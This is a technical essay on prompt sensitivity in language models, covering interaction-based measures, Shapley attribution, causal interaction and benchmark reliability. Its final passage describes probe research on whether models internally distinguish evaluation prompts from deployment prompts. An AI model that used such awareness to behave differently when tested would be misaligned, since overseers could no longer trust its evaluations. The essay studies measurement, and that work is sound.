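Under template 1 the model answers correctly only with both words, while under template 2 either word is enough. This difference appears only when a word is missing. With the complete question, the correct answer has a probability of 0.88 under both templates, so comparing answers, or even probabilities, would reveal no prompt sensitivity.

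In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models and found that trivial formatting changes altered most of the large interactions, often without changing the answer.

### From a question to its interactions

The items come from ARC and MMLU, and the parts are the words of a question and its options. For example, "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs", with the options chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles, has 13 parts. The template is fixed context, so it is never masked. The five templates differ only in details such as capitalization ("Answers:" or "ANSWERS:"), the number of colons (one or two), and the style of the option labels ("A." or "A)").

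For each question, the calculation has five steps:

1. Mask every possible combination of words, place what remains in a template, and record the log-odds of the correct answer's letter. With 13 parts, this takes 8,192 runs per template.
2. Convert these outputs into interactions. As well as AND interactions, Qin and colleagues use OR interactions, which are effects that appear when at least one word in a set is present. They split each output into an AND part and an OR part, and choose the split that makes the total size of all the interactions as small as possible. Thirteen parts give 16,384 interactions.
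3. Normalise the interactions within each template, so that the largest has a size of 1 and the smallest a size of 0. Each interaction keeps its sign.
4. Keep the interactions with a normalised size above 0.1 under at least one of the two templates being compared. These are the salient interactions.
5. Score the change in each salient interaction, then average the scores over interactions, pairs of templates and questions.

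The result is called Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity, or IPS. If I₁ and I₂ are the normalised values of one interaction under two templates, its score is

|I₁ − I₂| / [(|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2]

The score is 0 if an interaction stays the same and 2, the maximum, if its sign reverses. In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made a model switch from the correct answer, dogs, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.6242 to 0.6076, a score of 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.5175 to −0.0594, a score of 2.

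### Why changed interactions rule out additivity

If the template and the question had additive effects on the log-odds, changing the template would leave every AND interaction among the words as it was. To see why, write the output for template T and a set of words S as

v(T, S) = c(T) + u(S)

where c(T) depends only on the template and u(S) only on the words. The AND interaction of two words is then

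[c(T) + u(both)] − [c(T) + u(first)] − [c(T) + u(second)] + [c(T) + u(neither)]

The template's constant appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens for any non-empty set, because half of its subsets have a plus sign in the formula and half have a minus sign. This includes single words, since the effect of adding one word is the difference between two outputs that contain the same constant.

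Conversely, if every AND interaction among the words is the same under both templates, the two sets of outputs can differ only by a constant. The change in an interaction from one template to the other is itself a larger interaction, among the same words and the change of template. In the opening example, the pair's interaction falls by 4, so the three-way interaction of the two words and the template change is −4.

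These interactions are unwanted, because the correct answer is the same under all five templates. But the test covers only masked versions of one question, while PromptEval's additive model concerns complete questions. A template could raise the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount for every complete question and still change what happens when words are missing.

### How much the interactions changed

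When two templates led to different answers, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign. Between 42.6% and 47.4% kept their sign but more than doubled in size or shrank by more than half. Only 2.7% to 6.8% stayed stable, depending on the model.

Some change is unavoidable in these cases because the interactions have to sum to a different output, but the number of reversals is still striking. If the signs under the two templates were unrelated, half would reverse by chance.

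When the answer stayed the same, the interactions were more stable, but most still fell into one of the two unstable groups. In the individual questions that Qin and colleagues plotted, between 60% and 80% of the salient interactions were unstable even though the answer did not change.

They call this latent instability. The term is fair if it means the model would respond differently to damaged versions of the question, but that doesn't imply that its answer to the complete question is fragile. In the opening example, every interaction gets the maximum score of 2, yet the model answers the complete question equally well under both templates.

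### Fifty models and four factors

IPS ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for the base Mistral 7B, and no model family was consistently the most stable. Models with lower IPS tended to give the same answer more often under different templates, so IPS partly tracks visible prompt sensitivity.

Qin and colleagues link four factors to lower IPS: fine-tuning on instructions, larger size, a dense architecture and worked examples in the prompt. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The table gives a typical comparison and an exception for three of the factors.

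| Factor | Typical comparison | IPS | Exception | IPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B, base to instruct | 1.655 to 1.473 | OLMoE 7B, base to instruct | 1.711 to 1.723 |
| Size | Qwen2.5 instruct, 0.5B to 72B | 1.684 to 1.268 | OLMo base, 1B to 7B | 1.632 to 1.699 |
| Dense architecture | Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture) to Qwen3-4B (dense), both instruct | 1.580 to 1.484 | Mixtral 8x7B (mixture) to Mistral 7B (dense), both base | 1.695 to 1.752 |

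Fine-tuning has the most consistent association with IPS, which was lower after fine-tuning in 14 of the 15 pairs of base and fine-tuned models. Size is also clearly associated with IPS in most series, though the OLMo-2 models hardly improve between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

The evidence that dense architectures are more stable is weaker. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the researchers compared four of them with dense models of similar active size. The dense model had the lower IPS each time, but one of those dense models was OLMo 1B, which is unusually stable for its size. The mixture model in that pair, OLMoE, scored about the same as the dense OLMo 7B. Qin and colleagues suggest that changing the template may send the same words to different experts. This is plausible, and recording which experts were active would test it.

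IPS fell in every model tested when the prompts included worked examples, and for most models the largest drop came with the first example. But the effect of that example is hard to isolate because the prompts with examples also began with an instruction to choose the best answer and give only its letter, while the standard templates had no instruction. Testing the instruction without an example would have shown how much each contributed.

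#### Interactions among few words

The researchers then grouped the interactions by number of words. For a question with 13 parts, low-order interactions have up to four words, middle-order interactions have five to eight, and high-order interactions have nine or more. Low-order interactions were the most stable when the template changed, and high-order interactions were the least stable. All four factors reduced IPS mainly in the low-order group and had little effect on the high-order group.

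Overall IPS is an average over the salient interactions, so breaking it down shows which of them became steadier but not what made them steadier. The evidence in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* therefore doesn't support the claim, in the summary on its conference page, that this research found the "internal root cause" of prompt sensitivity. Showing a cause would require changing the low-order interactions themselves and checking whether the answers became less sensitive to the template.

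Rounding errors may also explain part of the instability of high-order interactions, because AND interactions of large sets amplify small errors in the outputs. The researchers ran the models in 16-bit precision, which rounds a logit between 16 and 32 to the nearest 1/64. If the rounding errors are independent, rounding the correct answer's logit alone would cause a typical error of about 0.4 in the AND interaction of all 13 words. Repeating a few questions in 32-bit precision would show whether rounding matters.

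### Does the model compute with these interactions?

Qin and colleagues treat interactions as the inference patterns that make up a model's internal logic. Their theoretical argument is a matching theorem, which states that the interactions reproduce the model's output for every masked version of the input. The theorem is true, but its proof only rearranges the terms of a sum and uses no property of neural networks. If the outputs for all 8,192 masked versions of a question were replaced with random numbers, the interactions computed from those numbers would still reproduce them exactly.

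An exact match also doesn't identify a unique set of interactions. Any way of splitting the outputs into an AND part and an OR part gives a perfect match, and so do the Fourier terms used by SPEX. For a single word, AND and OR are equivalent because both effects appear whenever the word is present, so an effect of 0.6 could be split into 0.6 for AND and 0 for OR, or 0.3 for each. Both splits have the same total size and fit the rule equally well, but IPS would count a switch from one to the other as a change.

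*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023), the source of the extraction method, acknowledges that the interactions could be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output and that no theory rules this out. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (2023) is less cautious and calls the salient interactions "faithful inference patterns".

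Li and Zhang proposed four tests that meaningful interactions should pass, and applied them to networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes:

- **Sparsity:** only about 20 to 80 interactions per input had a considerable effect.
- **Transfer between inputs:** a list of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient ones found in inputs of the same category.
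- **Transfer between networks:** when two networks learned the same task, between 50% and 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other, with the higher figures for the strongest interactions. Random sets of interactions overlapped by less than 5%.
- **Consistent direction:** an interaction usually pushed different inputs of a category towards the same classification, with an average agreement above 80%.

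Results like these are much better evidence than the matching theorem, because a table of random numbers would fail all four tests. Qin and colleagues ran a version of the first test on language models and found that the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions were enough to approximate the outputs for all the masked inputs. For a question with 13 parts, 3% is still about 490 interactions, and the extraction method is designed to find a sparse set.

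The tests of transfer make the main finding harder to interpret. Li and Zhang argue that if each input in a category produced entirely different interactions, those interactions would probably be noise. By the same reasoning, interactions that change when "Answers" becomes "ANSWERS" may be poor descriptions of how the model answers the question, and the instability could come from the description as much as from the model.

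Li and Zhang also found that transfer and consistency declined when they trained networks on wrong labels or noisy inputs, and they expect the same effect from tasks that are too hard for a network. This suggests another explanation for some of the four factors. Larger and fine-tuned models answer more questions correctly, so their interactions may be steadier because they know the material better rather than because they handle templates better. Comparing models only on questions that all of them answer correctly would help separate the two explanations.

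### What the measure can exaggerate or hide

#### Masks

The models used different masks. Some used a token for unknown words, some used a padding token, and many of the Qwen models used a token that also marks the end of a text. Qin and colleagues consider masking a clean way to remove a word's meaning. But a question with end-of-text markers in the middle is unusual input, and some comparisons between models also compare different masks. In the Qwen3 instruct series, IPS fell with size except between 4 and 8 billion parameters, where it rose from 1.484 to 1.499. The mask also changed at that point, from the end-of-text token to a padding token for images. This could be a coincidence, but using one type of mask throughout the series would show whether it is.

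Incomplete prompts affect high-order AND interactions even more than they affect Shapley values. The AND interaction of all 13 words gives the complete question no more weight than any of the 8,191 masked versions.

#### The output scale

The cancellation argument holds only if effects are additive in the log-odds of the correct letter against all other tokens. A template might have a simpler effect, for example making the model more likely to begin with a word instead of a letter. This can change the interaction between two words of the question even if every effect is additive in the logits. Suppose the correct letter is initially as likely as the wrong letters combined, and the two words each lower the wrong letters' logits by 2. If the template raises the combined logit of the remaining tokens from 2 below the correct letter's logit to equal it, the interaction changes from −0.87 to −0.46.

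This problem is likely to be worse for base models and for prompts without examples, where less of the probability goes to the four letters. Fine-tuning and worked examples could help partly by reducing this problem. Computing log-odds among only the four letters would avoid the influence of other tokens, but with more than two options, the log-odds can still contain interactions even when the logits are additive.

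#### Normalisation

Normalising within each template can hide a real interaction. If a new template doubled every interaction, the effect of every word would depend on the template, but the normalised values would be identical and IPS would be 0.

Normalising by the largest interaction can also create apparent changes. If the largest interaction doubles and all the others stay the same, the normalised values of the others fall by half, and each gets a score of 0.67. The 16,384 interactions include the empty set, whose AND term is the output with every word masked and therefore contains the template's constant. If the calculation includes that term and it is the largest, a purely additive change of template would rescale the normalised values of all the others.

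Normalisation can't reverse a sign, so the reversals are more reliable evidence than the changes in size. But an interaction needs to pass the threshold under only one template to count as salient. A change from 0.11 to −0.001 could therefore count as a reversal, even though a small interaction has disappeared.

#### Relative changes

The IPS formula gives that small change a score of 2, the same as a change from +1 to −1. It also weights all salient interactions equally, even those that contribute little to the answer.

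As a rough benchmark, suppose the interactions under two templates are unrelated, with half having opposite signs and the rest differing in size by a factor of five. The average score would then be 1.67, and 16 of the 50 models scored higher. By this standard, most of the published scores are high, but differences between models are hard to interpret without knowing how large the changed interactions were.

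Varying the salience threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 barely changed the ranking of the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.99. The masks, output scale and normalisation were kept the same, so this doesn't show whether the ranking depends on them.

Qin and colleagues also compared IPS with a simpler measure, the cosine similarity between a model's final hidden states under different templates. By cosine similarity, the base model was more stable than the fine-tuned one in 8 of 15 pairs. They conclude that hidden states are too coarse, partly because researchers generally consider fine-tuned models more robust. But matching that expectation isn't independent evidence that IPS is the better measure.

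#### Short questions

The number of runs doubles with each extra word, so the main results cover only short multiple-choice questions. For open-ended tasks, the researchers chose a limited number of important words and phrases and treated the rest as fixed context. The four factors had similar effects there, mainly in Llama 2 models. Paraphrasing and reordering the instructions also gave similar results. But the cancellation argument doesn't cover paraphrases that replace the parts themselves, such as changing "bald or balding" to "losing their hair or bald".

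### Why irrelevant cues look more additive

These results seem to conflict with Boix-Adsera and Tessler's finding that animal lists and reworded stories have nearly additive effects. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) adds similar evidence from shopping decisions. GPT-4o compared six pairs of products under every combination of three sales cues (social proof, authority and scarcity). A neutral sentence replaced each missing cue to keep the length at three sentences. None of the interactions between cues was significant in log-odds, although six pairs are too few to rule out moderate ones.

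Part of the explanation is that the task doesn't require irrelevant cues to interact. But the word "NOT" changes which option is correct, so its effect must depend on the other words. A question therefore has large interactions that a template can strengthen or weaken. If a template makes every effect 20% stronger, an interaction of 5 in log-odds becomes 6, while an interaction of 0.1 between two cues becomes only 0.12.

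The experiments also differed in how they removed parts of the prompt. Replacing one animal with another, or a sales cue with a neutral sentence, leaves a complete and readable prompt, while masking half the words of a question does not.

The largest difference may be in how the researchers summarised the results. A share of variance gives large effects the most weight and includes the additive ones, whereas IPS leaves out the template's constant and gives all salient interactions equal weight. Suppose a new template shifts the log-odds of every masked version of a question by the same amount, apart from independent deviations of about 0.1. If the log-odds vary by about 1 between masked versions, an additive model would explain more than 99% of the variance. But a typical AND interaction among ten words would change by about 3, because the small deviations accumulate.

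Both descriptions could therefore be true of the same model. Qin and colleagues already have the outputs needed to check this, since they ran every masked version of each question under all five templates. Splitting the variance of those log-odds would show how much comes from the template alone, the words, and the interaction between them.

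## What can a causal account of a prompt claim once effects interact?

People who ask what part an instruction played in an answer may mean any of these questions:

- **Single-case effect:** how would the model have answered this input under a different instruction?
- **Average effect:** how much would the new instruction change the answers over a set of inputs?
- **Share:** how much of this answer is due to the instruction?

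Experiments can measure the single-case effect once we specify the new instruction. To measure the average effect, we must also specify the set of inputs. Calculating the share further requires a rule for dividing the joint effect, which experiments can't determine.

### One input, many inputs and a share

In the review table, replacing the positive question with the negative one lowers P(yes) for the positive review from 0.95 to 0.05. That difference is the full effect of the replacement in this single case. A researcher can measure it directly by running the same model on the same input under both instructions, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment.

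The average effect depends on the mix of inputs. If a proportion q of the reviews are positive, the same replacement changes P(yes) by 0.90 × (1 − 2q) on average. The average change is 0 for an even mix and −0.54 if 80% of the reviews are positive.

The sentence-pair experiment by Kim and colleagues contains a real example. The table shows the percentage of pairs that Qwen3-4B labeled correctly under a neutral prompt and under a prompt that stressed contradiction. Entailment means that one sentence follows from the other.

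| Correct label | Neutral prompt | Contradiction prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 87.4 | 77.8 | −9.6 |
| Contradiction | 80.7 | 97.0 | +16.3 |
| Neither | 89.2 | 84.4 | −4.8 |
| All pairs | 85.8 | 86.4 | +0.6 |

The average effect is close to zero only because the test set contains the three labels in nearly equal numbers. If 60% of the pairs were entailments and the other labels had 20% each, the same changes would lower accuracy by 3.5 points.

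These figures don't show that the label causes the difference, because the researchers compared different sentence pairs, and contradictory pairs may also differ in length or vocabulary. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* distinguishes effect modification, where the effect of one cause differs between groups, from interaction, which concerns the joint effect of two causes. To show an interaction in the causal sense, an experimenter has to change both causes, for example by rewriting the same review from positive to negative.

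The trouble with shares is easiest to see in a medical example. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give these risks of lung cancer:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.50% |

Smoking and asbestos together add 4.39 percentage points to the risk. Smoking adds 0.84 points without asbestos and 3.83 points with it, so its share of the total is either 19% or 87%. The share for asbestos is either 13% or 81%. The smaller shares sum to 32% because they omit the interaction of 2.99 points, which occurs only with both exposures, and the larger ones sum to 168% because they count it twice. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally and gives smoking 53% of the total. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but the four risks provide no reason to prefer it to another split.

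### What an interaction rules out

A nonzero interaction rules out any causal model in which the instruction and the input affect the output along separate paths whose effects add up on the scale used to measure the output. The size of the interaction measures how far the output departs from what such a model predicts.

The interaction depends on the scale, as it did with probabilities and log-odds. Smoking multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos multiplies it by 6.1. If the two effects multiplied, exposure to both would multiply the risk by about 52, but the actual figure is 40.9. The interaction is therefore negative for ratios, though it is positive for differences in risk. VanderWeele and Knol add that if both causes have an effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of these two scales. Reporting an interaction without naming the scale therefore shows little more than that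 both parts matter.

Some interactions, like the one in the review table, survive every increasing change of scale. They rule out more models, but they still don't locate the mechanism. Consider two imaginary networks:

- The first network turns a positive question or a positive review into +1 and a negative one into −1, and adds the two numbers. The sum is 2 or −2 if question and review match, and 0 if they don't. A late component answers "yes" when the sum is far from 0.
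- In the second network, the question switches on one of two circuits. One looks for praise in the review and the other looks for criticism.

Both networks can produce the review table exactly. The first processes the question and the review separately until the last step. In the second, the question changes how the network processes the review. An interaction index is the same for both because it uses only the outputs, and different indices would also divide those outputs differently.

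### Are Shapley values causal quantities?

Each difference in the Shapley formula compares the outputs for two versions of the prompt, so the formula averages causal effects. Researchers disagree about what should replace an absent part when the parts are related in the real world.

The paper that introduced SHAP chose the average over values that tend to occur with the known features as its baseline, and used the average over all values as an easier approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the average over all values is the right baseline.

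Their example is a model that copies its first feature and ignores its second. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, learning only the second feature raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because it reveals the first. The original definition therefore gives each feature 0.25, although the model never uses the second. If the average ignores the correlation, the first feature gets 0.5 and the second gets 0.

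Janzing and colleagues justify this by separating the real-world features from the numbers fed into the program. In the world the two features may always match, but an experimenter can type in any combination. Only those numbers cause the output, so an explanation of the program doesn't need to include how the features affect each other in the world.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, reject that separation because it leaves out indirect effects. In one of their examples, the season affects the temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone. Suppose the model predicts 10 more rentals for each extra degree. On a certain winter day, the temperature is 4 degrees below the yearly average, but winter days are usually 10 degrees below it. The model predicts 40 fewer rentals than average, which the methods divide as follows:

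| Method | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Janzing and colleagues | 0 | −40 |
| Causal Shapley value, both orders | −50 | +10 |
| Causal Shapley value, season always first | −100 | +60 |

Janzing and colleagues' method attributes the result to the cold. Causal Shapley values attribute it to the winter, and give the day's temperature a contribution in the opposite direction because it was mild for the time of year. Both descriptions are accurate, since the first covers only the program and the second covers the program together with the weather.

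The view of Janzing and colleagues is the natural one for most prompts, because editing the instruction leaves the input unchanged. But some systems choose the instruction automatically. A customer-service program might select a more formal instruction whenever a message looks like a complaint. Rewriting the message would then change the reply both directly and through the new instruction, and a developer who wanted the total effect would need the approach of Heskes and colleagues. *cc-Shapley* (2026) continues the debate, stating in its subtitle that measuring multivariate feature importance "needs causal context".

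Both approaches still need a rule for dividing interactions. Heskes and colleagues show this with XOR, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the inputs are random and the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. Suppose the first input comes before the second in the causal order but has no influence on it. If the calculation uses only that order, the values become 0 and 1/2, although the function and the data haven't changed.

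The review table has the same structure. With a random question and review as the baseline, the question's value is 0.225, but it would be 0 if the question always entered first and 0.45 if it always entered last. The fact that instructions usually come first in a prompt is a poor reason to give them no credit.

### Joint action in a mechanism

Epidemiologists have long distinguished statistical interactions from mechanisms. In *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs*, VanderWeele and Robins (2009) warn that an interaction in a regression doesn't imply that any mechanism involves both causes. They instead use sufficient causes, which are sets of conditions that together guarantee an outcome.

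According to *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012), two causes have a sufficient cause interaction if, for at least one individual, the outcome occurs with both causes present but not with either one alone. For prompts, the individuals are the items in a test set, the outcome might be a correct answer, and the causes might be an instruction and a worked example.

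A positive interaction doesn't guarantee this pattern:

| Item | Neither | Instruction only | Example only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both parts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Misled by the example | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The model answers the item in the bottom row correctly with neither the instruction nor the worked example. Adding the worked example alone makes the answer wrong, and adding the instruction as well makes it correct again. The interaction is +1, as in the top row, but here the model doesn't need both parts to answer correctly.

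VanderWeele and Richardson prove that a positive interaction in a population is enough if neither cause ever prevents the outcome. Without that assumption, a stricter condition is enough:

P(outcome with both) > P(with the first only) + P(with the second only)

The lung cancer figures pass, since 4.50% is more than 0.95% + 0.67%. If nothing else explains the differences between the groups, some people would develop lung cancer after both exposures but not after either one alone. This holds even though the interaction is negative on the ratio scale.

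With three parts, the sign of the AND interaction is even less informative. The three-way interaction is +1 if a correct answer needs all three parts, but it is also +1 if any one part is enough, because the formula then gives 1 − 3 + 3 − 0. Even when no part ever does harm, the three-way term proves that some item needs all three parts only if it exceeds at least one of the three single-part effects.

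Researchers who study language models can often do without these inequalities, because they can run every combination on the same item and look for the pattern directly. An epidemiologist, by contrast, sees each person under only one combination. The inequalities become useful again when a model samples its answers. For such cases, according to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), VanderWeele and Robins gave each sufficient cause a random variable that determines whether the cause works on a given occasion.

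Yet even a complete set of outputs can leave the mechanism open. VanderWeele and Richardson describe an individual whose outcome occurs when exactly one of causes 2 and 3 is present, or when all three causes are. Two sets of sufficient causes fit all eight combinations:

- causes 1 and 2 together, cause 2 without 3, or cause 3 without 2
- causes 1 and 3 together, cause 2 without 3, or cause 3 without 2

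Cause 1 works with cause 2 in one description and with cause 3 in the other. Researchers could not find out which is right from any further experiment on the outputs, so they would have to look inside the model.

For many decisions, developers don't need to know why the parts of a prompt interact. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, note that epidemiology can't directly study the biological mechanisms behind an interaction, but that knowing how causes depend on each other still matters for clinical and public health decisions. Likewise, a developer who knows that a prompt works only with both of its parts can keep both without knowing why.

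### Misleading templates that worked

An early challenge to the idea that models follow instructions came from Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the researchers wrote more than 30 templates for it in five categories:

- instructive, such as asking whether the second sentence can be inferred
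- moderately misleading, such as asking whether it is a paraphrase
- extremely misleading, such as asking whether the text is sports news
- irrelevant, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long
- empty, with only the two sentences

They trained most of the models on between 4 and 256 examples set in one of these templates. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, received its examples in the prompt instead. Irrelevant templates worked as well as instructive ones for every model, whatever the number of examples. Every model did worse with at least one of the two misleading categories, though not always the same one. Many misleading templates still did about as well as instructive ones. Empty templates generally did much worse. The choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no", mattered far more than the meaning of the template.

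Webson and Pavlick concluded there was little evidence that models understood instructions as people do. The causal conclusion should be narrower, because the examples also conveyed the task. If either the instruction or the examples are enough to convey the task, replacing the instruction has little effect while the examples are present, so the result doesn't show what the instruction would do alone.

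Testing without examples would separate the two, but most of the models barely beat guessing in that setting. The exceptions were T0 models, which were trained on hundreds of prompts. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did equally well with instructive and misleading templates. T0++, which was trained on the most datasets, was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between all the template categories, and even it did surprisingly well with some absurd templates.

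These findings are now out of date. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model described at the start reversed its labels on most film reviews when instructed to, which a model that ignored its instructions couldn't do.

### Do instructions and examples share a mechanism?

If examples can replace an instruction, both might produce the same internal representation of the task. Davidson and colleagues tested this on about 50 simple tasks. To find the attention heads that matter, they gave a model an uninformative prompt, set one head's output to its average under informative prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They did this separately for instructions and examples, and kept the 20 highest-scoring heads from each.

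The two lists shared only 4 heads in the Llama 3.1 8B models and 7 in the Llama 3.2 3B models. That is still well above chance, since two random lists of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would share 0.4 on average.

Adding both the instruction vector and the example vector usually raised accuracy more than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from intervening more strongly. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt use different, partly overlapping mechanisms. They acknowledge that their method's failure to find a common representation doesn't prove that none exists.

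Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a task representation shared by prompts that give instructions and prompts that give examples. They translated each attention head's output into the words it most strongly promotes. Some heads, which they call lexical task heads, promoted words that describe the task. For example, one head promoted "cities" both when the prompt asked for Japan's capital and when it gave only examples of countries and their capitals. Other heads, which they call retrieval heads, promoted the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

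The study covered 17 simple tasks in 13 models, and its main results come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On average, instructions and examples shared 73% of a task's lexical task heads.

To test whether these heads affect answers, Yang and colleagues recorded their average activity under informative prompts and inserted it, scaled up, while the model read a prompt with no task, such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the performance, depending on the task. Activity recorded from instructions worked about as well as activity recorded from examples. Activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have this effect. This control was needed because the model answered the unaided prompts incorrectly, so any disturbance could only have raised its accuracy.

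#### Why the two findings differ

The overlaps of 4 heads in 20 and 73% can both be right, even though both experiments included Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, because the experiments measured overlap differently. Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer and used one list for all tasks. Yang and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, by the words they promote, and counted only prompts that led to correct answers.

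Yang and colleagues also set a low threshold. A head qualified if at least one of its top ten words matched in at least 10% of the prompts of a given style. They varied these thresholds and tried word lists written by other models, but they acknowledge that the criteria are partly subjective. They also acknowledge that instructions and examples differ in other ways, and that lexical task heads are only part of how a model represents a task.

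#### An explanation of prompt sensitivity

Yang and colleagues also offer a mechanism for prompt sensitivity. On one task, finding antonyms, accuracy differed by up to a factor of four between prompts. They propose that differently worded prompts activate the same lexical task heads to different degrees, and that weak activation leaves the retrieval heads without enough guidance. Several results support this:

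- Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly.
- In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number or strength of these heads as the researchers added examples.
- Strengthening the heads corrected some of the prompts that had failed. More retrieval heads then favoured the correct answer, and they favoured it more strongly.
- Ambiguous examples activated a competing task. In a task about products and their makers, the researchers included the pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea", which could also be a product and its country. The heads for the intended task became weaker and those for the competing task became stronger.

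This is better evidence of joint action than any interaction index, because the researchers changed an internal component and observed the effect on the next one. In their account, the task heads filter what the retrieval heads extract from the input. Such a filter would produce large interactions between instruction and input. The two-circuit network described earlier works similarly.

This evidence doesn't prove that a weak signal caused the errors, because a stronger signal can fix an answer even when the error had another cause. Large interventions can also push a model outside its normal range. When Yang and colleagues moderately amplified the heads for the Python programming language, the model switched from JavaScript to Python and wrote matching Python code 90% of the time. When they amplified the heads too much, the model only repeated the word "Python". The experiments also didn't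 measure how the effect of the task heads varies from one input to another, so nobody yet knows how much of the interaction between an instruction and its inputs this mechanism explains.

### What a defensible claim contains

A causal claim about a prompt can be exact without describing any mechanism, provided it specifies:

- **the intervention:** which text replaced which, and what stayed the same
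- **the baseline:** what stood in for anything removed
- **the inputs:** the single case or the set of cases
- **the output scale:** accuracy, probability or log-odds
- **the interaction terms:** how much the effect varied with the other parts, on that scale

The results of Kim and colleagues support a claim of this form. With the neutral prompt as the baseline, switching to the contradiction prompt raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on their test set by 16.3 percentage points for contradictions and lowered it by 9.6 points for entailments. The 25.9-point difference between these effects is effect modification, because the researchers didn't edit the sentence pairs. The claim doesn't depend on which attention heads are responsible or on the choice of index.

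The claim that "the prompt contributed 0.6 points" comes from the same data, but it would mislead a user whose documents mostly contain entailments. Kim and colleagues would also have to name the rule that divides the joint effect before they could say what share of an answer came from the prompt. They would need experiments inside the network, like those of Yang and colleagues, to say how the prompt changed the way the model processed the sentences.

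## What does prompt sensitivity say about a model's stability?

A model can be stable in at least four senses, and it can have one kind of stability without the others:

- A single answer is stable if the model gives it under every wording that keeps the meaning.
- An average score is stable if the model gets about the same share of a test set right under each wording.
- A ranking is stable if each wording puts the models in the same order.
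- A measured trait, such as a preference or a tendency to flatter users, is stable if different ways of measuring it agree.

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions under two templates.

| Model | Correct under template 1 | Correct under template 2 | Answers gained | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 78 | 70 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 76 | 75 | 0 | 1 |

Model A keeps its average and its first place, but 30 of its answers change between right and wrong. Only one of model C's answers changes, yet it rises from third place to second because model B loses eight correct answers. A model's rank can therefore change even if its answers hardly do, so rank changes like those in Brittlebench don't show that every model involved is unstable.

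The table contains no evidence about traits. If model C came out far ahead when the same questions were open-ended, the multiple-choice scores wouldn't be a good measure of general knowledge, even if they barely changed between templates. Stable answers are also compatible with the unstable interactions that Qin and colleagues measured.

### More items or more prompts?

When researchers compare models, they need to know how much of the difference between scores would remain with new prompts and new items. Generalizability theory, which Messing used to separate sources of error, expresses this as a reliability coefficient:

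reliability = model / [model + prompt-by-model/k + item-by-model/n + residual/(k × n)]

Each name stands for a variance component, k is the number of prompt versions, and n is the number of items or blocks of items. The model component is the variance between the models' true averages. A reliability of 1 means a new set of prompts and items would reproduce the differences between models exactly, and researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.80. The prompt main effect is left out because it shifts every model's score equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

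Adding items doesn't reduce the prompt-by-model component, because the reliability formula divides it only by k, the number of prompts. Suppose the model component is 1, the prompt-by-model component is 4 and the others are negligible. Reliability is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20 with one prompt, regardless of the number of items, and 1/(1 + 4/16) = 0.80 with 16 prompts.

#### A probe that depends on its prompt

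*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports an extreme case of prompt sensitivity. Several research groups have measured whether a model's internal activity distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They record the activity on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that describe normal deployment, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction in the space of possible activity. The model's score is how well this direction separates other texts labelled "testing" or "deployment" at the layer where it works best.

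Many prompts can announce an evaluation, and the method doesn't specify which to use. Noël wrote six evaluation openings and six deployment openings, combined them into 36 pairs, called wrappers, and placed them around identical tasks. Noël then ran all of them on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. With one wrapper, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, which implies that the wrapper-by-model component is about 47 times as large as the model component. Unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541, still short of 0.80 because the item-by-model component remains. A reliable comparison would therefore need more wrappers and more items.

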